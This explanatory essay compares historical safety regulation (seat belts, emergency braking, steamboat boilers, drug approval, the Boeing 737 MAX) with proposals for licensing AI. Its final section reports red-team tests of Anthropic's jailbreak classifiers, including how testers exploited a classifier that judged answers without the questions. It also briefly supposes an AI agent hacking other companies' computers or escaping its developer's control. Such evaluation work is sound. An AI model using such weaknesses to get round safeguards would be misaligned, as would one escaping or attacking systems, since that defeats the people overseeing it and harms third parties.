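Manufacturers first fitted lap belts, partly because states required them. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Kahane (2015) says Wisconsin began requiring them in 1961 and about half the states had similar laws by 1964. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for all new cars. The first standards took effect in January 1968. Manufacturers then added a separate shoulder belt to most cars, but only 15 to 25 per cent of people who fastened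 the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt. NHTSA required a combined three-point belt from September 1973.

Kahane reports that lap belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by 27 per cent, while three-point belts reduce it by 45 per cent. A reel that let people lean forward but locked in a crash made the shoulder strap comfortable enough to wear. Despite these improvements, most people still did not fasten their belts.

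NHTSA tried to increase seat belt use with an interlock. From September 1973, most new cars would not start until the people in the outer front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it, partly because a heavy bag on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In October 1974 Congress forbade the agency to require interlocks, and NHTSA replaced them with a warning lasting four to eight seconds. Belt use in NHTSA's city surveys then fell from 19 per cent in 1976 to 11 per cent in 1979.

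The next attempt put the duty on the driver. In July 1984 the Department of Transportation ordered manufacturers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but promised to drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate belt-use laws. This gave manufacturers a strong reason to campaign for such laws. New York's law took effect first, in December 1984, and by 1987 29 states had laws in effect. Belt use rose from 14 per cent in 1984 to 42 per cent in 1987.

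These laws do not explain all the later progress. Most states had one by 1990, when belt use was 49 per cent, and use kept rising through years of publicity and police enforcement. In 2025 it reached 91.3 per cent among adults in front seats, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). The same survey found higher use in states where the police can stop a driver for a seat-belt offence alone. NHTSA also still regulates belt reminders. In early 2025 it required longer warnings for front seats and new ones for rear seats, but it has since eased the rule after manufacturers asked for more time and flexibility, as Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports.

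### What the belt and the law each contributed

A belt saves lives only if people wear it, so its benefit depends on two factors multiplied together:

share of deaths prevented = reduction in risk for a wearer × share of people who wear belts

Seat belts reduce the wearer's risk of death by 45 per cent. At the 1984 level of use, 14 per cent, they prevent about 6 per cent (0.45 × 0.14) of the deaths that would otherwise occur in the front seats of cars. At 90 per cent use, they prevent about 40 per cent. Even a belt that saved every wearer would have prevented only 14 per cent of these deaths at the 1984 level of use, so better belt engineering alone could not have matched what the ordinary belt achieved once most people wore it. A belt-use law would also have done little without a good belt.

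NHTSA took about ten years to establish the 45 per cent figure. Early researchers compared injuries among people with and without belts, and some estimated reductions of more than 70 per cent. But people who buckle up also tend to drive more carefully, so these comparisons attributed some of the effect of careful driving to the belts.

A better method compares the driver with the front passenger in the same crash. Kahane describes a study of cars in which at least one of the two died between 1977 and 1985. When neither wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, a ratio of 0.98. When only the driver wore one, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, a ratio of 0.49. Since both people were in the same crash, the difference suggests that the belt halved the driver's risk of death. The study combined this with three similar comparisons and estimated a 48 per cent reduction, close to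 the 45 per cent that NHTSA uses.

Once belt-use laws made it an offence to be unbelted, the data became unreliable because some survivors falsely told the police they had been wearing a belt. Estimates made with the same method jumped, showing belts preventing more than 60 per cent of deaths, and NHTSA had to develop a correction.

The simple multiplication also wrongly assumes that people with and without belts are equally likely to have a serious crash. The National Safety Council reports that 91.2 per cent of people wore belts in 2024, but 48.4 per cent of those killed did not. Out of every 100 people killed, about 52 wore a belt. If belts cut the risk by 45 per cent, about 94 belt wearers would have died without them, so belts saved 42. Adding the 48 who were unbelted gives 142 potential deaths, of which belts prevented about 30 per cent.

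So 40 per cent is probably too high for cars. Belts work better in light trucks, where they reduce the risk of death by 60 per cent. For cars and light trucks together, NHTSA's official estimate is that belts directly saved 12,174 people in 2012. Another 21,696 people died, so belts prevented about 36 per cent of potential deaths in a year when 86 per cent of people in front seats wore them.

### The estimate of 613,501 lives

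Kahane also estimated how many lives all the main safety devices had saved in American cars and light trucks. His method starts from actual deaths and removes one device at a time, beginning with the newest. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags. Earlier studies suggest that 510 would have died without the airbags, 879 without belts as well, and 1,000 if the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960. In this example, the devices together saved 619 drivers.

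Applying this to every year from 1960 to 2012 gives 613,501 lives saved, 329,715 of them by seat belts. The yearly figure rose from 115 in 1960 to 4,835 in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988. Kahane attributes the jump after 1984 to the belt-use laws.

This estimate covers what the devices did, whether or not a law required them. General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors fitted steering columns that collapse in a crash to all their North American cars for 1967, before the federal standard took effect in January 1968. By Kahane's estimate, these columns have saved about 80,000 people. The manufacturers may have acted with regulation in mind, since Congress had passed the safety act in 1966 and the government was preparing a similar requirement for the cars it bought. Regulation seems more likely to have caused the adoption of head restraints, which rose from 12 per cent of 1968 cars to 88 per cent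 of 1969 cars, as the standard took effect in January 1969. Head restraints reduced neck injuries but had no measurable effect on deaths.

The total also depends on what people would have done without the devices. Kahane calls part of his method "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the individuals who survived. He adds that if deaths had kept rising, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter driver licensing, which would have saved some of the same people.

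Road deaths per mile travelled fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles and greater belt use alone would have reduced them by 56 per cent, so other changes must have removed more than half of the remaining risk. Roads, emergency medicine and attitudes to drunk driving all improved over the same period, and the evidence does not support crediting the whole decline to technology or to vehicle standards.

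### Whether safer cars made drivers careless

Kahane's method assumes that people drive the same way however well their cars protect them. The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged this assumption in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975). He argued that a driver who feels safer will take more risks, such as driving faster, and that some of the danger will shift to pedestrians.

Peltzman used statistics from 1947 to 1965, before the federal standards, to estimate how deaths varied with income, speed, alcohol consumption, the number of young drivers and other factors. He then predicted how many people would have died from 1966 to 1972 without the standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the new devices. Peltzman found that actual deaths were about as high as he had predicted, and concluded that riskier driving had cancelled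 the benefit. His time-series data also suggested that fewer people had died inside cars and more pedestrians had been killed.

Seven years was a short time to find an effect. Many cars on the road in 1972 were older than the standards, and few people wore belts. In Kahane's model, all vehicle safety devices together prevented only 5 per cent of potential deaths among people in cars and light trucks that year. If this is right, Peltzman had good reason to reject the 20 per cent figure. But the true effect was also small enough to be hidden by the other things that change road deaths from year to year, which could explain his result without assuming that drivers had become more careless.

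States introduced belt-use laws at different times, which made a better test possible. In "The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities" (2003), the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared belt use and deaths across the American states from 1983 to 1997. They used the laws to isolate changes in belt use that were not simply responses to how dangerous each state's roads had become. A law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points if the police could enforce it only after stopping a driver for something else, and by about 22 points if they could stop a driver for not wearing a belt.

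Cohen and Einav found that greater belt use reduced total road deaths. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in those deaths. This is good evidence against Peltzman's claim that careless driving cancels nearly all of the benefit, although some people may still drive less carefully with a belt on.

They also found that belts saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA's figures implied. A likely reason is that careful people obey a new belt law first, while the drivers most likely to crash keep ignoring it. The large share of unbelted people among those killed in 2024 fits this explanation. An earlier NHTSA comparison of 11 countries and Canadian provinces with belt-use laws came closer to the official figure. The fall in deaths there implied that wearing a belt cut a person's risk by 47 per cent on average.

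The same question applies to AI safeguards. A company that installs a filter might then give its AI agent access to more money or have fewer people check the agent's work. The seat-belt evidence suggests that the added risk need not cancel the filter's benefit, but the outcome depends on how the company reacts.

### Certifying cars in America and Europe

American manufacturers achieved these gains under self-certification, without asking the government to approve each car. NHTSA buys some cars to test, and it investigates complaints. Since 1974, manufacturers have had to repair safety defects free of charge.

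European governments use type approval, which is a form of licensing. A manufacturer submits a new model to the approval authority of one European Union country, and the authority has a technical service test it. Once the authority approves the model, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the Union. The authority also checks that the factory keeps building the car as approved.

Self-certification is quicker for the manufacturer, but it lets a dangerous car reach the road. It also depends on the company reporting what it knows. General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, about a decade after its engineers first noticed the fault. The switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

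Type approval has a different weakness, because a manufacturer can design a product to do well on the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. European authorities and the US Environmental Protection Agency had both approved these cars. The EPA approves vehicles' emissions before sale, even though NHTSA does not approve their safety. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The European Union has since required more checks on cars already in use and empowered the European Commission to order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

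The European Union has far fewer road deaths per person than the United States, but Americans drive more, often in larger vehicles, and the two places have different roads, speed limits and drink-driving laws. The gap therefore isn't evidence that type approval works better. The American record does show that binding standards can accompany very large safety gains without approval in advance, which makes it one of the best precedents for anyone who wants rules for AI but opposes licences.

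### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit it to at least 95 per cent of their new American cars and light trucks, in two stages ending in 2026. NHTSA negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, who save money when there are fewer crashes. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 companies kept their promise.

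The pledge required little, however. A system could qualify if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, one at 12 miles per hour and one at 25, and it did not have to detect pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby noted that brakes built to this standard did not help with collisions at intersections. IIHS encouraged better systems by publishing ratings for buyers. It added a pedestrian test in 2019 and later a nighttime version, and most current systems do much better than the pledge required.

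Even so, IIHS asked for a binding rule after finding that pedestrian systems worked badly at night, according to its president (quoted in Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA issued one in 2024. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

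The manufacturers' trade association called this a "disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers. It asked NHTSA to reconsider, but the agency made only small changes in November 2024. The association sued in January 2025. The court suspended the case in February at the government's request while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. The agency's administrator explains in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology has improved more slowly than expected. Preliminary tests of 2025 models found that they could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. The agency has also asked for evidence about false alarms, since a car that brakes for no reason may cause a crash. The proposal is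 still open for comment, so the 2029 deadline still applies.

A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the extension "an unnecessary delay". If NHTSA's own estimate is right, two years without the rule could lead to roughly 700 more deaths, though fewer if manufacturers improve their systems anyway. But a deadline the technology can't meet would not prevent those deaths either. Congress and the railroad commission faced much the same choice in the 1890s.

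Voluntary action put a basic system in nearly every car before the binding rule took effect. But the pledge set a level that manufacturers could reach easily, and NHTSA and the industry still disagree about the cost of going further. Voluntary commitments by AI labs could turn out the same way, with every company keeping a promise that covers only the easier part of the problem.

### Why harm from AI is harder to count

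NHTSA could correct its estimate for seat belts because crashes are common. About 30,000 people died in American cars and light trucks in a typical year in the 1980s, and the government recorded every fatal crash. A device that prevented 45 per cent of those deaths would save 13,500 lives a year, while chance alone would rarely change the total by more than a few hundred.

Suppose instead that an AI safeguard prevents 45 per cent of a type of accident that happens ten times a year, reducing the expected number from 10 to 5.5. Chance could easily produce a difference that large, so a regulator might need several years of data to tell whether the safeguard worked. By then the labs would have replaced the models several times. Comparing accident counts would be useless for an accident expected once in a thousand years.

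Car crashes are also local. Even a terrible one kills few people, and the rest of the country can learn from it before the next model goes on sale, so self-certification and recalls are tolerable for cars. A recall would come too late for an irreversible harm such as the release of a pathogen.

Crashes don't adapt to seat belts either, and Kahane reports that the belts' effectiveness has stayed fairly stable over time. But an attacker who learns how an AI system's filter works can look for a way around it.

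The methods of car safety therefore suit AI failures that are frequent and limited, such as misdirected payments by AI agents. If companies had to report these failures, a regulator could compare losses before and after each new safeguard, set a standard based on what worked, and order repairs to products that didn't meet it.

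## Inspection and approval: steam boilers, medicines and aircraft

American carmakers can sell a new model without prior safety approval. But after 1852, American steamboats could not carry passengers until a federal inspector had passed them, and the makers of medicines and airliners still need approval today. For steamboats, medicines and aircraft, this section describes what went wrong before the rule, what the rule required, whether harm fell afterwards and what it cost.

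### Steamboats and the acts of 1838 and 1852

James Watt kept the pressure in his steam engines low because he thought high pressure too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and more economical, and American steamboats adopted them. Their boilers often exploded. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

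Engineers first tried to make boilers safer by fitting valves to release steam when the pressure rose too high and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Nancy Leveson explains why in a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Nobody yet understood what happened inside a boiler. Designers had also assumed that careful, competent people would run it, but crews had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

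State laws did not help much either. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and several other states followed, but these laws covered only travel within each state, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that summer.

The law was weak. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that inspectors had to examine each boiler twice a year but had no criteria for judging it. Their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The act also strengthened liability by telling courts to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners were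 too poor to pay damages, so this presumption achieved little. Some lawyers now propose a similar presumption for AI.

The act of 1852 created a federal inspection service, which the government paid for. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The act required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and a passenger steamboat could not get its papers until it met the act's requirements.

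Langlois and colleagues provide yearly estimates of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers. Combined into three periods, they give these rates:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first act took effect | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52, under the first act | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60, under the second act | 2 | 28 |

Boilers were already becoming safer before the act of 1838, and when Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no significant effect from the act. In a simple before-and-after comparison, which ignores the trend, the act appears to have cut explosions by more than half.

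They did find a large effect from the second act. There were 16 explosions in 1852 and 5 in 1853, although traffic had grown. Their projections of the earlier trends imply about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but there were 47. The yearly difference between projected and actual explosions shrank from about 17 in 1853 to about 4 in 1860, so the act may have mainly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

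New equipment may also deserve some of the credit. Boilers usually exploded at or near a dock, because the pump that fed them water ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The "doctor pump", which kept working while the boat was docked, became common just before 1852. The act then required an adequate supply of water, so the pump's effect is hard to separate from the law's.

The paper does not estimate what the system cost. Western boat owners had wanted the inspections reformed, partly so that the government would pay for them. The new service also made mistakes. The Treasury introduced a controversial safety device, the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which Bernhardt (2008) counts as a failure in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*.

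### One history told in two ways

In Leveson's account, people trusted steamboat owners' self-interest for too long, until public anger forced Congress to act and the law of 1852 corrected the problem. Langlois and colleagues call a similar account by the historian John Burke "a kind of Whig history", meaning a story of steady progress towards enlightened government. They argue that steamboats were growing safer from the start, and that the government may have helped more by paying for research into boilers than by regulating them.

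Both accounts are factually correct. Traffic on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, so total deaths could rise even as each journey became safer. Supporters of licensing can therefore cite the total, while opponents can cite the death rate per journey.

The suggestion about research is plausible but weaker than the finding about the law. In the 1830s the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, and its team blew some up in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But only 500 separate copies of their report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of long extracts, which may have done more good. The statistical analysis did not test the effect of either publication.

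A history like this can show how an inspector who has a physical test to apply and is not paid by the owner might prevent explosions that a less independent inspector with no test would not. The history covers only one service on one group of rivers, so it cannot show how much inspection reduces harm on average.

### From factory explosions to the engineers' code

The 1852 act did not apply to boilers in locomotives or factories. In 1880, 170 American boilers exploded and killed 259 people, according to an insurer's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Leveson reports that in 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, where inspectors had enforced high standards since the late nineteenth century. These totals are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country, but a difference in that number is unlikely to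 explain a 27-fold difference in deaths by itself.

In March 1905 an old boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The boiler shot up through three floors and the roof, and the explosion and fire killed 58 people. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* describes how Massachusetts then set up a Board of Boiler Rules, which published its boiler laws in 1908.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) turned this work into a national standard. Its president, who ran a boiler company, proposed the project in 1911, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee. Manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies took part. The first edition of the code, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 pages on how to design, build, inspect and test a boiler. States later wrote the code into their laws.

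Engineers wrote the boiler requirements and kept them up to date, and the states made them compulsory. This precedent appeals to people who want engineers rather than politicians to write the rules for AI. But the engineers acted after they had learned from decades of explosions how boilers fail, and after one state had passed a law.

ASME credits the code with "greatly influencing public safety", but its account gives no death rates from before and after the code. The code probably saved lives, but a fall in deaths after 1915 would not show how many, because insurers had already been inspecting boilers for decades, steel and welding later improved, and electric motors replaced steam engines in many factories.

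### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring drug companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had at most 180 days to refuse an application.

This law worked well against thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. The FDA kept it off the American market, although the manufacturer had sent supplies to some American doctors for trials. In West Germany, the drug was on sale for about four years before its maker withdrew it. Thalidomide is therefore one of the best arguments for approving drugs in advance, but it supports the approval system the United States already had.

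Congress nevertheless used the scandal to pass a much stricter law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The law also removed the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people. Senator Estes Kefauver, who led the campaign for the law, mainly wanted to stop companies from charging high prices for drugs that did nothing.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how the 1962 law affected the number of new drugs. He reports that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing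 drugs. His model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients saved by not buying useless ones, and found that the loss was much larger. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug spending.

Peltzman's case has several weak points:

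- **Few data.** He fitted the model to only 15 yearly figures. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His model explains that fall by conditions in the market, but if it missed the real cause, the same cause could have kept the number low afterwards.
- **Harder science.** Chemists may have made the easy discoveries already. Peltzman's answer is a comparison with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of discoveries would not explain why the United States fell behind.
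- **The value of a drug.** Peltzman relied mainly on what people bought, which is a good guide only if doctors soon learn which drugs work. Many patients recover without treatment, so a useless drug can keep its reputation for years. He repeated the analysis with experts' ratings of the drugs and reached the same conclusion.

The British comparison makes it likely that the law did reduce the number of new drugs, though perhaps by less than he estimated. Its effect on patients is less certain. Peltzman's paper leaves out drug safety, so his "tax" does not count any deaths or injuries that the law prevented. He also compared one approval system with a stricter one, so his result is evidence against adding a test of usefulness and removing the deadline. It doesn't show that patients would be better off if companies could sell drugs without approval.

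Policymakers gave studies of these costs an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay. By 1976 a new drug cost about $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years, according to *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major reason for the higher costs and risks, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Critics of AI licensing fear that it would also raise costs and concentrate innovation in large companies.

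### Delay against harm avoided

An authority can mistakenly approve a dangerous product or hold back a useful one. The second mistake attracts less publicity, because nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to approve products slowly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra year of testing delays ten good drugs, each of which would have saved 500 lives in that year, and keeps one bad drug off the market. The delay causes 5,000 deaths. If doctors would have noticed the bad drug's effects after 1,000 deaths, the testing did more harm than good. If the effects were slow to appear and the drug would have killed 20,000 people first, the testing saved a net 15,000 lives.

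The case for approval in advance is strongest where harm would be large before anyone noticed or could stop it. This applies much more to an open-weight model than to a chatbot that gives poor advice but runs on a company's own servers, where the company can correct the fault the same day.

An authority can also shorten the delay without dropping the test. In 2020 the FDA authorised COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the start of the pandemic, after trials on tens of thousands of people. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic study, finds that this faster approval had "unprecedented net benefits". However, the FDA had an unusually clear reason to hurry, and governments had promised to buy the vaccines.

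### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Both crashes began with a faulty sensor. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when it appeared too high. Two sensors measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. On the Indonesian flight, a false reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up.

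Boeing could have included a simple safeguard, software that compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off when they disagree. This is fail-safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Boeing added this safeguard before the MAX returned to service. The original design relied on pilots as the backup, though most of them did not know that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a result the pilot called "catastrophic".

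The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff published in 2020, explains how this design won approval. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. Four of these employees knew about the 10-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another raised concerns in 2016 about false sensor readings and repeated activation, but only inside Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39 per cent of the delegated employees who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

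The rules also gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS look unimportant. In 2013 its staff decided not to describe the software as a new function, because they feared that doing so would lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the delegated employees agreed. If approval is much stricter for a new feature than for a change to an old one, a company will be tempted to describe new features as changes. A licensing authority for AI would face the same problem, because AI developers update their models often.

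The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so Boeing did not simply evade the system. The inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA's guidance did not deal properly with new technology in old designs, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the inspector general also found that the delegation structure did not make the employees independent enough of Boeing.

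This history complicates the arguments of both sides in the AI debate. Boeing had excellent engineers and strong commercial reasons to avoid a crash, and the grounding of the MAX cost it billions of dollars. It still left a dangerous system dependent on one sensor, because it was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus and wanted to avoid the cost of retraining pilots. Huang's argument that a company will hold back a bad product depends on its managers knowing that the product is bad and being willing to hear it.

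The MAX also had a licence, but the FAA, which was supposed to be a second layer of protection, depended on information from people whose salaries Boeing paid. The same commercial pressure could weaken both the design and the check on it, a common-cause failure in an organisation rather than a machine. A licence for AI would have the same flaw if the authority relied on a lab's staff to run the tests and decide which results to pass on. Evaluators who have their own access to the model and report directly to the government would reduce the risk.

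The FAA's power to act after an accident also mattered. It let the MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash, then grounded it three days after the second, when China, the European Union and other authorities had already done so.

### What happened to delegation afterwards

The FAA took back the final checks on each finished 737 MAX in 2019, and on each 787 in 2022. From September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors did the checks in alternating weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two groups had similar findings, and that the agency let Boeing resume all these checks in July 2026. Government inspectors could then spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

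This was a sensible trial of delegation, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and it may become less careful now that the trial is over. The checks also show only that a particular aircraft is safe and matches its approved design. They would not have revealed the problem with MCAS, which was in the design.

Approval of new aircraft designs has become slower. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, in October 2026 after years of delay, and that the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Airlines bore part of the cost of the delay.

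Investigators studied the MAX in such detail because it crashed. When an FAA engineer makes a company redesign a part that would have failed, there is no accident and usually no report that the public reads. Famous disasters therefore make approval look worse than it is, while thalidomide, the FDA's most famous success, makes it look better. Citing only one kind of case can support almost any conclusion about licensing, and even both together don't show how often approval works.

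### Would drug-style approval suit AI?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether governments should approve frontier models as they approve medicines. They define approval regulation as a system that sets minimum requirements for experiments and makes a licence depend at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple version would be a poor fit for frontier AI and identify four main difficulties.

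One difficulty in licensing AI is defining the product. A medicine has a fixed formula, so patients take the same pill that was tested in the trial. But a developer can change an AI model after approval, and a customer can connect it to tools that the licensing authority never tested.

AI also involves deep uncertainty about the harm. Drug regulators do not know in advance which side effects a medicine will have, but they know how to look for them and can estimate their rates from a trial. A trial of 3,000 patients, for example, can detect a side effect that affects one person in 100. For some of the dangers people fear from AI, nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. About 3,000 test conversations would not show that a model will never escape its developer's control.

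Harm from AI may also spread beyond its users. A bad medicine mostly injures the people who take it, so a trial can limit the danger to volunteers, but an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers harms people who never agreed to the experiment. This makes approval before release more valuable, though the attack on Hugging Face showed that the test itself can be dangerous.

AI is also difficult to license because many parties share the work. One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may sell it to a hospital, whereas a drug company can usually take responsibility for its whole product. An authority that licenses only the original developer may miss dangers that arise later, but licensing everyone would require it to judge thousands of applications.

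Carpenter and Ezell think regulators can overcome some of these difficulties by experimenting, learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests. The boiler laws are an encouraging example, since Congress replaced an ineffective inspection with one that worked. But this took 14 years, during which explosions killed more than 1,500 people on the western rivers.

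## Controlled tests of AI safeguards

After 1852, a steamboat inspector could test a boiler by filling it with water under pressure, which pushed on every seam. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is red-teaming, but red-teamers find only the weaknesses they think of, so the result depends much more on who does the testing and how hard they try.

Developers have five main kinds of safeguard to test. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read the user's request and the model's answer and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the text a model learns from, so that it never acquires the knowledge. Sandboxes and shutdown controls restrict what an AI agent can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review such methods in the *International AI Safety Report*, with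 advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. They conclude that technical safeguards do not work reliably in every setting, and that preventing some harms may take several safeguards at once.

### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training alone is weak against people who are trying to defeat it. Bengio and colleagues describe a public contest that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a Claude model against a set of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. The model refused 14 per cent of these attempts to get information about chemical weapons when refusal training was its only protection, and more than 95 per cent when classifiers were added.

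Anthropic calls these classifiers constitutional because they start from a written list of rules. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations, and the engineers train the classifiers on them. When a new danger appears, the engineers can change the list and repeat the process.

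Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had answers to all ten in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though some testers extracted harmful information.

This was a harder test than a set of recorded attacks, because the testers could learn from their failures. But the version they attacked refused far more requests than later versions did. The 95 per cent figure comes from automated tests of an improved version, which refused an extra 0.38 per cent of users' requests and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. So the best evidence that the classifiers were strong comes from a different version than the evidence that they were practical to use.

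### A cheaper successor

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described Anthropic's next designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The old output classifier evaluated an answer without the question, and testers had learned to exploit this. The new classifiers evaluate the two together. To save money, the final system first runs a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a full classifier.

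In the table, a weakness counts as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
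| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the best-supported result. If the earlier design raised the cost of running a model by about as much as Sharma and colleagues' design did, the final system raises it by less than 1 per cent.

The evidence on strength is weaker because the testers found so few weaknesses. At the rate for the small-then-larger system, they would have expected to find about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the three newer systems, they found 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence of an improvement, but the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

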